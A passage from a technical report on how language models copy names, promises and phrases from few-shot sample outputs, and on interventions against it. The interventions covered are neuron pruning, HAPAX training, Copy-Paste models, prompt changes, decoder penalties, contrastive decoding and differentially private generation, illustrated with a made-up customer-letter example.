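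They also propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. When they removed the top 3% of heads together with the late neurons, recall on patterned items fell by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. This only weakly supports the proposal, because if the heads worked only through these neurons, removing both should do little more harm than removing one. The extra damage suggests that each contributes at least partly on its own.

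The middle-layer result held up on ordinary tasks. With five examples, the model's F1 score for judging the sentiment of film reviews was 0.889 with all neurons active, 0.896 without the middle neurons and 0.857 without the late ones. For translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, BLEU (which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale to 100) changed by −0.8 to +0.2 points without the middle neurons and fell by 3.6 to 12 points without the late ones.

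When Doan and colleagues removed the middle neurons, the share of distinct two-word sequences in the translations fell by 0.003 to 0.005. Less repetition would have raised it, so their figures don't support their claim that the removal also reduced repetition there. The evidence that the middle neurons contribute to repetition therefore comes only from the 100 looping texts. No experiment tested whether these neurons affect copying from a sample output.

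### Pruning the neurons that copy an answer

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, studied a fault much closer to exemplar leakage. They treat a wrong answer as a copying error if it also appears among the answers in the examples. They searched for the neurons behind such errors using a vowel-counting task. After "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →" the right answer is 3, and an answer of 1 or 2 is a copying error.

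The search took four steps:

1. Collect vowel-counting prompts on which the model gives a copied wrong answer.
2. For each prompt, measure the gap between the total probability of the answers in the examples and the probability of the right answer.
3. Raise one neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and add up how much each step changes the gap. This is Integrated Gradients, a general method for working out how much one input contributed to an output.
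4. Average each neuron's scores over all the prompts, and permanently set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

In outline, the score of a neuron with normal value $\hat w$ is

$$A = \hat w \int_0^1 G'(\alpha \hat w)\, d\alpha$$

where $G(w)$ is the gap when the neuron has the value *w*. For a single neuron the integral equals $G(\hat w) - G(0)$, the difference the neuron makes to the gap. Take made-up numbers. If the example answers have a total probability of 70% and the right answer has 20%, the gap is 50 points. If those figures are 50% and 40% without the neuron, the gap is 10 points, and the neuron scores 0.4.

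Ali and colleagues pruned between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer. They chose the layer and the percentage by accuracy on new vowel-counting prompts, and then used the same pruned model for everything else. They tested GPT-2, Bloom, OPT and Llama models, and also Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The tests included 18 short tasks with one to four examples. This selection shows accuracy before and after pruning:

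| Model and task | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, lower case to upper case | 24% → 51% | 92% → 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 6% → 19% | 11% → 25% |
| OPT-2.7B, present to past tense | 20% → 32% | 68% → 75% |
| Bloom-560M, last item of a list | 43% → 54% | 72% → 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, country to capital | 11% → 11% | 25% → 25% |
| Bloom-560M, person to religion | 49% → 52% | 63% → 61% |

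Most scores rose or stayed the same, and the few losses were small. The gains can't come from tuning on each task, because Ali and colleagues chose the neurons using only the vowel-counting task. Pruning the same share of neurons at random mostly had no effect. One exception was GPT-2 Small on the upper-case task with one example, where random pruning raised accuracy from 24% to 34%, about a third of the gain from pruning the chosen neurons.

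In the list task, the model has to copy a letter from the new item, and pruning made it better at this. That is encouraging if the aim is to keep useful copying. If the same held for the letter to Tomas, the pruned model could still copy "Harrow Kettles" from his complaint.

But the neurons may do more than copy. Most words have only a few vowels, so a wrong count will often match an example's answer by chance, and some "copying errors" were probably miscounts. Ali and colleagues also found that pruning improved the models' *task vectors*, which are much like function vectors. Copying may have been getting in the way of working out the task before pruning. It is equally possible that the pruned neurons interfered with the task for some other reason, and that this interference produced the copied answers.

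All of these tests scored short answers. They don't show whether the pruned neurons contribute to an error such as "Orla", which comes after a cue in the text of a letter.

### Leaving copied tokens out of training

Pruning changes a model after it has learned to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried to keep copying from developing during training. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text.

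In ordinary training, the loss covers every token. HAPAX leaves out any token that an induction head could have predicted, which means any token whose pairing with the token just before it has already occurred in the context. If $U$ is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a training text contains the letter to Orla and then a second letter that starts "Dear Orla, thank you". HAPAX leaves the second "Orla", the comma, "thank" and "you" out of the loss, because each one follows the same token as it did in the first letter. If the second letter starts "Dear Tomas" instead, "Tomas" stays in the loss, because it has not followed "Dear" earlier in the text.

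This training method penalizes copying as well as withholding the reward for it. A token counts toward the loss only if it hasn't followed the current token before, so an exact induction head's prediction is wrong at every position that counts. The model gets no credit for copying "Orla" correctly but is still penalized for copying it wrongly.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. They then tested three kinds of ability. The first was repeating 25 random tokens. The second was a set of extractive tasks, where the model picks its answer out of the input. The third was 34 abstractive tasks, where the model has to produce something new, such as a country's capital:

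| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 25 repeated random tokens (after 5,000 training steps) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| First of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Person named in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Abstractive tasks, right answer not in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on the random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. The drop came from the choice of which tokens to ignore, because a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions still scored 93.5% after 5,000 steps. Performance on abstractive tasks barely fell overall, and the HAPAX model was better at naming capitals, with 42.3% correct against 29.6% for the ordinary model.

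The last row is the most relevant to sample outputs. In these prompts Şahin and colleagues removed any example that had the same answer as the test question, so a model that copied an answer was always wrong. On the sentiment task the ordinary model got 2.7% right and the HAPAX model got 36.8%. With larger models of 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model got 20.6% and the HAPAX model got 86.7%.

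Function vector heads and concept induction heads still developed in the HAPAX model, which fits the evidence that task inference doesn't depend on token copying. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the logit of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two of the ten strongest in the ordinary model. HAPAX therefore seems to have weakened induction and also encouraged heads to suppress copying, as we would expect if copying is wrong wherever the loss applies.

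The main results come from one random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained models with two more seeds, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, and also in the 2.8-billion-parameter models. Many of the absolute scores are low, with translation accuracy averaging only about 4 to 6% in the smaller models, so the abilities that HAPAX preserved were weak to begin with.

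HAPAX also makes a model worse at predicting text. After 5,000 steps, the model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, against 2.67 with ordinary training. This means it gave the actual next token about a third as much probability as the ordinarily trained model did, on geometric average. Some of this gap comes from the intended loss of copying. But the model also found the person named in a sentence only 20% of the time in an extractive task, so it might leave "Tomas" out of the letter as well as "Orla".

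A stricter version also ignored tokens that closely resemble a copied one, leaving out 52.5% of the tokens. It reduced copying further, and accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%.

In one test on longer text, Şahin and colleagues had each model continue 100 passages for up to 128 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency. It judged 84% of the ordinary model's continuations not fluent, mainly because the model soon began to repeat itself. The HAPAX model produced "somewhat fluent" text 70% more often than the ordinary model. As with the repetition neurons, the copying here was from the model's own output.

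Induction heads seem hard to remove because training finds some way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss. Several simpler methods failed before HAPAX. One penalized prefix-matching attention, but the model learned to copy anyway by attending one position further along and reading the information there. Another reset any head whose score went above 0.3 to random weights. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. When the training software's record of recent changes to those heads was also reset, training got stuck.

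### Giving copying its own output

The fourth approach builds copying into the model as a separate part. Godey and Artzi (2026) did this in *Copy-Paste Language Models* to improve copying, but their design also makes copying easier to see and control.

Besides the usual output step, which scores the vocabulary, a Copy-Paste Language Model has a second one, the copy head, which scores earlier positions in the text. It puts a weight $a_j$ on each position *j*, much as an attention head does, and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token:

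$$p_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{j:\,t_j = w} a_j$$

A gate then mixes this with the ordinary prediction $p_{\text{vocab}}$:

$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(w), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

*c* is the probability that the ordinary output assigns to a special "copy" token, and *s* is the weight that the copy head puts on a "none of these" option. The model learns both from the usual next-token loss, with no instruction about when to copy.

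Godey and Artzi trained Copy-Paste models and matching ordinary ones with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They then tested the largest models on a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, and counted every attention head with an induction score above 0.3 as an induction head. On inputs of 128 tokens in total, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the Copy-Paste models had 4.

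The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Those that could attend to the whole text predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 of a uniform guess. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model copies, at least when the architectures differ.

Godey and Artzi argue that a separate copy head helps, even though attention can already find any earlier token, because the ordinary output step is a bottleneck during training. That step links tens of thousands of vocabulary scores to a much shorter list of numbers. In their 135-million-parameter model, over 99% of the error signal (measured by its length as a vector) was lost as it passed back through this step, while the copy head kept up to 85% at early positions. Models that read single bytes don't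 have this bottleneck, because their vocabulary is only 257, and they gained nothing from a copy head.

Better copying helped in other ways. After further training on instructions, the 1.7-billion-parameter models scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average across mathematics, coding and instruction following. On long few-shot prompts, the full-attention version's score rose from 20.7 to 28.3. The copy head adds about 3% to the computation at this size. Few-shot tasks may therefore benefit from copying, and suppressing it everywhere would lose that benefit.

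In Godey and Artzi's main experiments, the model opens the gate as far as it has learned to, with no cap to limit how much it reuses examples. Godey and Artzi warn that the design may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted content from the input more faithfully. The gate opened wider as documents grew longer, so a prompt with many long samples might lead to more copying.

The design could nevertheless make a useful control possible, because the copy head chooses positions and a developer knows which positions belong to the samples. Suppose that after "Dear" the gate is at 0.8, and the two outputs give these made-up probabilities:

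| Name | Ordinary output | Copy head | Final probability | Final probability with the sample blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orla | 10% | 90% | 74% | 2% |
| Tomas | 60% | 10% | 20% | 92% |

In the last column, the copy head can't point at the sample letter, so all its weight goes to "Tomas" in the complaint. This assumes the gate stays at 0.8. But blocking the sample would also raise the share of the "none of these" option and partly close the gate, so the ordinary output would count for more. The few remaining induction heads could still promote "Orla" through that output, and measuring how much would take an experiment.

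### Comparing the interventions

None of these experiments put a finished letter or report in the prompt and measured how much of it the model copied. Pruning copying neurons comes closest, because it targets wrong answers taken from examples and left most other scores intact. Niu and colleagues switched off entrainment heads, which also lowered performance only slightly on most of their tests. Nobody knows whether either result carries over from one-word answers to names and promises in running text.

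For a developer who can change the model's weights, the middle-layer repetition neurons are the easiest target for reducing loops, and the copying neurons are the easiest for reducing leaked answers. HAPAX is more useful as an experiment than as a fix, because it requires training a model from scratch and weakens the copying needed to write a letter. A fair test of any of these methods would run the swap test with and without the change, and measure both how much required text survives and how many forbidden items leak.

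| Target | Effect on copying | Cost | Long generated text tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | Far fewer loops, but repetition returns if more heads go | Accuracy on pattern tasks down 19–31 points | Yes, for loops only |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | Loops down by up to 40% | Recall on patterned items down 38–68 points, and worse translations | Yes, for loops only |
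| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | Fewer loops | Recall on patterned items down 1.5–7 points | Yes, for loops only |
| 1–10% of the neurons in one layer, chosen by vowel counting | Fewer wrong answers taken from the examples | Small losses on a few tasks | No |
| The training loss on copyable tokens (HAPAX) | Accuracy on repeated random tokens down 66% | Training from scratch, with worse text prediction and extraction | Up to 128 tokens, rated for fluency |
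| The output step (Copy-Paste models) | Better copying with fewer induction heads | Training from scratch, with about 3% more computation | Yes, in mathematics and coding, but not for reuse of examples |

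## Can copying be reduced through the prompt or the decoder?

Most developers use a model through a service that gives them no access to its heads or neurons. They can still rewrite the prompt, split the work into several calls, or change the settings of the decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities.

### Changing the samples

| Change to the prompt | What it plausibly acts on | What can still go wrong |
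|---|---|---|
| Different names and phrases in each sample | Induction heads, whose attention it splits | Details that all the samples share |
| Placeholders instead of names | Induction and entrainment, which lose the name | Details the developer missed |
| New samples for each call | The spread of copies across a dataset | Copying within each call |
| A description instead of a sample | Induction and entrainment, which lose nearly all their material | The format |
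| An instruction not to reuse wording | The rest of the model, which has to outweigh the copying | Copying, if the push is strong enough |

If the sample letters are addressed to different people, the induction heads split their attention among the names. A 6-point increase in the logit, which would raise "Orla" from 1% to 80%, becomes 2 points for each of three names, and the three together reach only about 19%. But if all three letters include a promise of a repair by Friday, varying the names doesn't stop the model from copying the promise, so it also helps to search the samples for runs of words that they share.

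OpenAI's sample phrases contain placeholders, such as "{email}" for a customer's email address. A model can copy a placeholder too, and might open a letter with "Dear [customer name]". But a program can find a stray bracket much more easily than a wrong name.

Rotating the samples doesn't make any one reply less likely to copy. If 6% of replies copy a phrase from their sample, the rate stays at 6% with 50 samples in rotation, but phrases from any one sample appear in only about 0.12% of replies. Rotation therefore helps a synthetic dataset but does little for Tomas.

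Describing the letter instead of including a sample leaves the model very little to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe a good result and its constraints, though the reason given is that too much detail can make answers mechanical. But a prompt without a sample lacks the format that the sample supplies, which mattered a lot for Llama 3.1 8B in the sorting task at the start of this report.

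An instruction such as "Do not write Orla" puts "Orla" in the prompt once more. Entrainment would then slightly favour the name, and the letter could show signs of the effort to avoid it, as Holtzman and West's stories did. A rule such as "take names and dates only from the complaint" avoids the extra mention because it doesn't name the forbidden content.

### What the laboratories advise

The demonstration prompt in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide lets the model vary the sample phrases and forbids it to use the same one twice in a conversation. Neither rule covers the worked example at the end of the prompt, where a reply begins its answer with "You'd like to know about our family plan options." The reply that OpenAI printed from a real run has "You'd like to know the cost of international service" in the same place. The prompt's instructions tell the model to echo the customer's request, but they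 don't specify the words "You'd like to know."

The guide adds that when two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt. If samples work partly as instructions, a rule against reusing them probably belongs after them.

OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), which covers a voice model, gives a similar warning about overused sample phrases. It recommends a short rule against repeating sentences, along with a list of phrases that must stay, such as legal wording. A fair measurement of copying must also separate required text from forbidden text.

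In the guide's demonstration, the model kept replying "Got it" until the developers added the rule, and then its replies varied. The printed prompt contains no sample phrases, so this demonstration shows repetition between turns rather than copying from a sample. Another demonstration is closer to copying: the prompt had an instruction to give a short line "like 'I'm checking that now'", and the model's output was "I'm checking that right now".

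xAI's *Speech to Speech API* documentation presents the same tendency as a reason to use examples, since the model follows sample phrases closely. Besides varied examples, Anthropic recommends tags that separate them from the instructions. It also recommends explaining the reason for a rule. For the letters, that might mean writing "these letters went to other customers, so their names and promises don't apply here".

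Each of these demonstrations is a single exchange, so it can't show how much a rule reduces copying. A developer can measure the reduction by running the swap test with and without the rule.

### Drafting with one model and editing with another

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues developed BARE to combine the variety of base models with the reliability of instruction-tuned ones. A base model sees three real examples and writes a new item. An instruction-tuned model then corrects each draft separately, without changing its theme. The researchers generated 1,000 items this way for each of several tasks and fine-tuned a small Llama model on them. These are the results when Llama-3.1-70B wrote the drafts:

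| | Instruction-tuned model alone | Base model alone | BARE, edited by Llama | BARE, edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: average similarity | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Mathematics: accuracy after training | 17.8% | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Coding: average similarity | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 | 0.471 |
| Coding: accuracy after training | 26.0% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.4% |

On mathematics, editing kept the variety of the drafts and made them much better training data. The small model scored 21.8% before any training. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 22.4% instead of 17.8% for the instruction-tuned model alone. Editing also helped when an instruction-tuned model wrote the drafts, although accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower than with drafts from a base model.

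In the coding task, the base model repeated phrases from its examples. Editing left the average similarity about the same, so there is no sign that it removed those phrases. This may be because the editing prompt, at least in its mathematics version, includes an instruction to make each item more similar in style to the examples. BARE also uses a base model to write the drafts, and Liu and Chu found that base models are more easily misled by irrelevant context. For letters, a developer would want the editor to check every name and promise against the complaint.

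### Asking for several items at once

If a model writes one item per call, it can't see what it wrote in the other calls. El-Hajjami and Salinesi had GPT-4.1-nano write software requirements either one or 20 at a time, with 500 items for each label. They then trained classifiers on the results and tested them on real requirements. With 20 per call, repeated three-word sequences fell by about a quarter and average similarity fell by 22 to 28%. The F1 scores rose on all four tasks:

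| Task | One item per call | 20 items per call | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| Quality requirements | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.688 |
| Functional requirements | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.845 |
| Defects | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.372 |

The large gain for security is relative to a very weak classifier. For defects, the real data was an unbalanced set of only 131 items, which made it easier to beat.

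El-Hajjami and Salinesi also had a model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to make its outputs as different as possible in meaning. Repeated phrases fell by a further 10 to 19%, but similarity in meaning hardly changed. The added variety did not always help, as F1 rose by 32.5 points for functional requirements but fell by 4.5 for security and 7.8 for defects.

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples, asked for several items in one response, and told the model to make the content of the new items different from the examples. Average similarity fell from 0.574 to 0.363 for emails and from 0.427 to 0.347 for mathematics problems. This is one of the few measured tests of an instruction to differ from the examples, but the instruction and the number of items changed together, so we can't tell which one helped.

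### Writing from keywords

Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025), in *METASYNTH*, use one model as a supervisor that writes the prompts for other model calls. All the calls went to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024:

1. One call extracts keywords from real seed documents.
2. Another call, in a role such as a financial technology entrepreneur, writes a document from the keywords.
3. Further calls summarise the document and compare it with earlier ones.
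4. If it is too similar, the supervisor adds related keywords, picks a new role and orders a rewrite.

MetaSynth compared its method with a fixed prompt containing five randomly chosen real documents, the model's earlier outputs, and an instruction to write something distinct. This amounts to rotating the samples and telling the model to vary its output. The financial documents from the fixed prompt were still the most repetitive, as measured by how much they could be compressed. They shrank by a factor of 3.67, compared with 3.15 for MetaSynth's documents and 2.74 for real web pages.

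Riaz and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B further on 25 million tokens of text. Its average scores on five tests in each field were:

| Further training | Finance | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| Half real documents, half from the fixed prompt | 63.2 | 50.5 |
| Half real documents, half from MetaSynth | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| MetaSynth documents only | 62.3 | 55.2 |
| MetaSynth documents with questions and answers | 66.0 | 60.2 |

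The paper's headline gains of 4.08% and 13.75% are relative, and the absolute gains are 2.6 and 7.3 points. In finance, MetaSynth documents alone made the model slightly worse, so the best result depended on the added questions and answers. MetaSynth also took about 3.6 minutes per document on a single thread, compared with a few seconds for the fixed prompt, and it often failed and had to restart.

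Riaz and colleagues use the keyword step to keep the seeds' text out of the new documents. This should limit copying by induction heads, because the call that writes each document receives keywords instead of sentences. Their overlap check doesn't test whether it does, because it compares the seed documents with the benchmark questions, not with the generated documents. *IdeaAnchor* also prevented leaks by using keywords, but its proposals met their requirements poorly.

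BARE, multi-sample prompting and MetaSynth have all been tested for diversity and training value. The only evidence about verbatim reuse from these tests is that the base model repeated phrases in the coding task, which Zhu and colleagues noticed by inspection. El-Hajjami and Salinesi's prompts contained no sample outputs, so there were none to copy.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

A decoder can lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If $c_w$ is the number of times token *w* has occurred, the usual adjustment is

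$$z'_w = z_w - \alpha_p\,[c_w > 0] - \alpha_f\,c_w$$

The *presence penalty* subtracts $\alpha_p$ once, however often the token has occurred, while the *frequency penalty* subtracts $\alpha_f$ for each occurrence. Some software includes the prompt in the count $c_w$, and some doesn't. If only the reply is counted, the penalties can't affect the first "Orla" in it, only later ones.

Suppose a presence penalty of 2 also applies to tokens in the prompt. In the first section's example, "Tomas" had a logit of 5, "Orla" 4 and "Sir" 1. Both names are in the prompt, so they each lose 2 points. The odds between them stay the same, and the probability of "Sir" rises from 1% to 9%.

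The penalty can remove the Friday promise, but it also affects words that the letter needs. In this table, the lead is the made-up difference in logits between a word in the prompt and an alternative that isn't there:

| Position in the reply | Word in the prompt | Alternative | Lead | Probability of the prompt's word, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "right by" | Friday | Monday | 1 | 73% → 27% |
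| After "writing to" | Harrow | us | 1.5 | 82% → 38% |
| After "a new" | kettle | one | 1 | 73% → 27% |

If the decoder always takes the most probable token, Tomas now gets a letter that thanks him for "writing to us", promises a repair by Monday and offers "a new one". The letter no longer names the firm or the product, and the new promise has no more basis than the old one. A frequency penalty also lowers the score of the full stop three times as much as that of "Friday", because the sample contains three full stops and one "Friday".

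*N-gram blocking* forbids any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text. Here is its effect on the faulty reply when *n* is 3 and the software includes the prompt:

| Part of the reply | Effect of blocking | What the model can still write |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear Orla" | None, since it is only two tokens long | The wrong name |
| ", thank you for writing to" | Blocked at "you" | Some other greeting, though the developer wants this one |
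| ". We will make this right by Friday" | Blocked at "will" | "We can fix this by Friday at the latest" |
| ". You should recieve" | Blocked at "should" | "You will recieve your kettle" |

Blocking breaks up the long copied runs and would improve any overlap score. However, it can leave the wrong name, the promise and the misspelling in the output, and it prevents the model from reproducing the required greeting.

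*Logit suppression* lowers the scores of chosen tokens, so a developer could ban "Orla" and "Fenwick" and leave "Harrow" alone. This suits a short list of names. But it works on tokens, so if "Orla" begins with the token "Or", banning that token also affects every other word that begins with it. Banning "Friday" would be wrong when a customer asks for a visit on Friday. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which logit suppression increased diversity, and note that maintaining quality may take a lot of manual correction.

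### Subtracting what the samples alone predict

A more selective method is to run the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with the samples alone. Let *E* be the samples and *q* the instructions and complaint. The decoder then scores each token by

$$s_w = \log p(w \mid E, q) - \beta \log p(w \mid E)$$

and converts the scores back into probabilities. A token that the samples predict by themselves gains little from the second term, while a token that depends on the complaint gains a lot. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and made-up probabilities, the greeting comes out like this:

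| Name after "Dear" | Full prompt | Samples alone | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orla | 73% | 90% | 22% |
| Tomas | 27% | 1% | 78% |

Unlike a presence penalty, subtraction distinguishes the two names, because only one comes from the samples. It should work against both induction and entrainment, since each would also promote "Orla" in the second run.

Subtraction also suppresses wanted reuse. Suppose "you" follows "thank" with a probability of 99% in both runs, while some unsuitable word has 0.1% with the full prompt and 0.01% with the samples alone. After subtraction, the unsuitable word has about 9%. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this damage but leaves more of the copying. A developer could instead turn subtraction off while the model writes required text, but would have to mark that text in advance.

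### Limiting the influence of any one letter

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has little effect on what a program outputs. For sample letters, it compares two sets, *E* and *E′*, that differ in a single letter. A procedure *M* meets the guarantee if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

$$P(M(E) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(E') \in S) + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that the developer chooses. Suppose that a generated letter would mention "Orla" 0.01% of the time if her letter were not in the set. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and a negligible $\delta$, including her letter can raise that to at most 0.027%.

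Differentially private few-shot generation uses this idea to write new sample letters from real ones. One way to do it is:

1. Divide 100 real letters into 20 groups of five.
2. Run the model once with each group in the prompt, and average the 20 sets of probabilities for the next token.
3. Add random noise to each average, and take the token with the highest result.
4. Repeat for the next token.

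Orla's letter is in only one group, so it can change any average by at most 5 percentage points, and the noise hides a change of that size. Induction heads still work as usual and may promote "Orla" strongly in that group, but averaging with the other 19 groups dilutes the effect. Noise could also push a nonsense token to the top, so the decoder usually chooses from a short list of tokens made without using the letters.

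The noise lowers the quality of the output. Suppose the best token leads the next one by 30 points, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The decoder then picks the worse token 1.7% of the time, and a letter of 22 tokens has a 31% chance of containing at least one worse token. With only ten groups, Orla's letter could move the average twice as far, so the same guarantee would need twice as much noise, and the chance of at least one worse token would rise to 97%. Some second-best tokens are harmless, but longer letters lose more quality because every token needs fresh noise and uses up part of the guarantee. Three to five samples are too few for this method.

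The developer can put the new letters in any number of prompts without weakening the protection for Orla, but that protection only limits the influence of any single letter. If all 100 real letters promise a repair by Friday, removing one changes almost nothing, so the new letters can repeat the promise. The protection also does not stop a model from copying the new letters. If one of them opens with "Dear Sarah", the reply to Tomas may wrongly do the same, even though Orla's name stays private.
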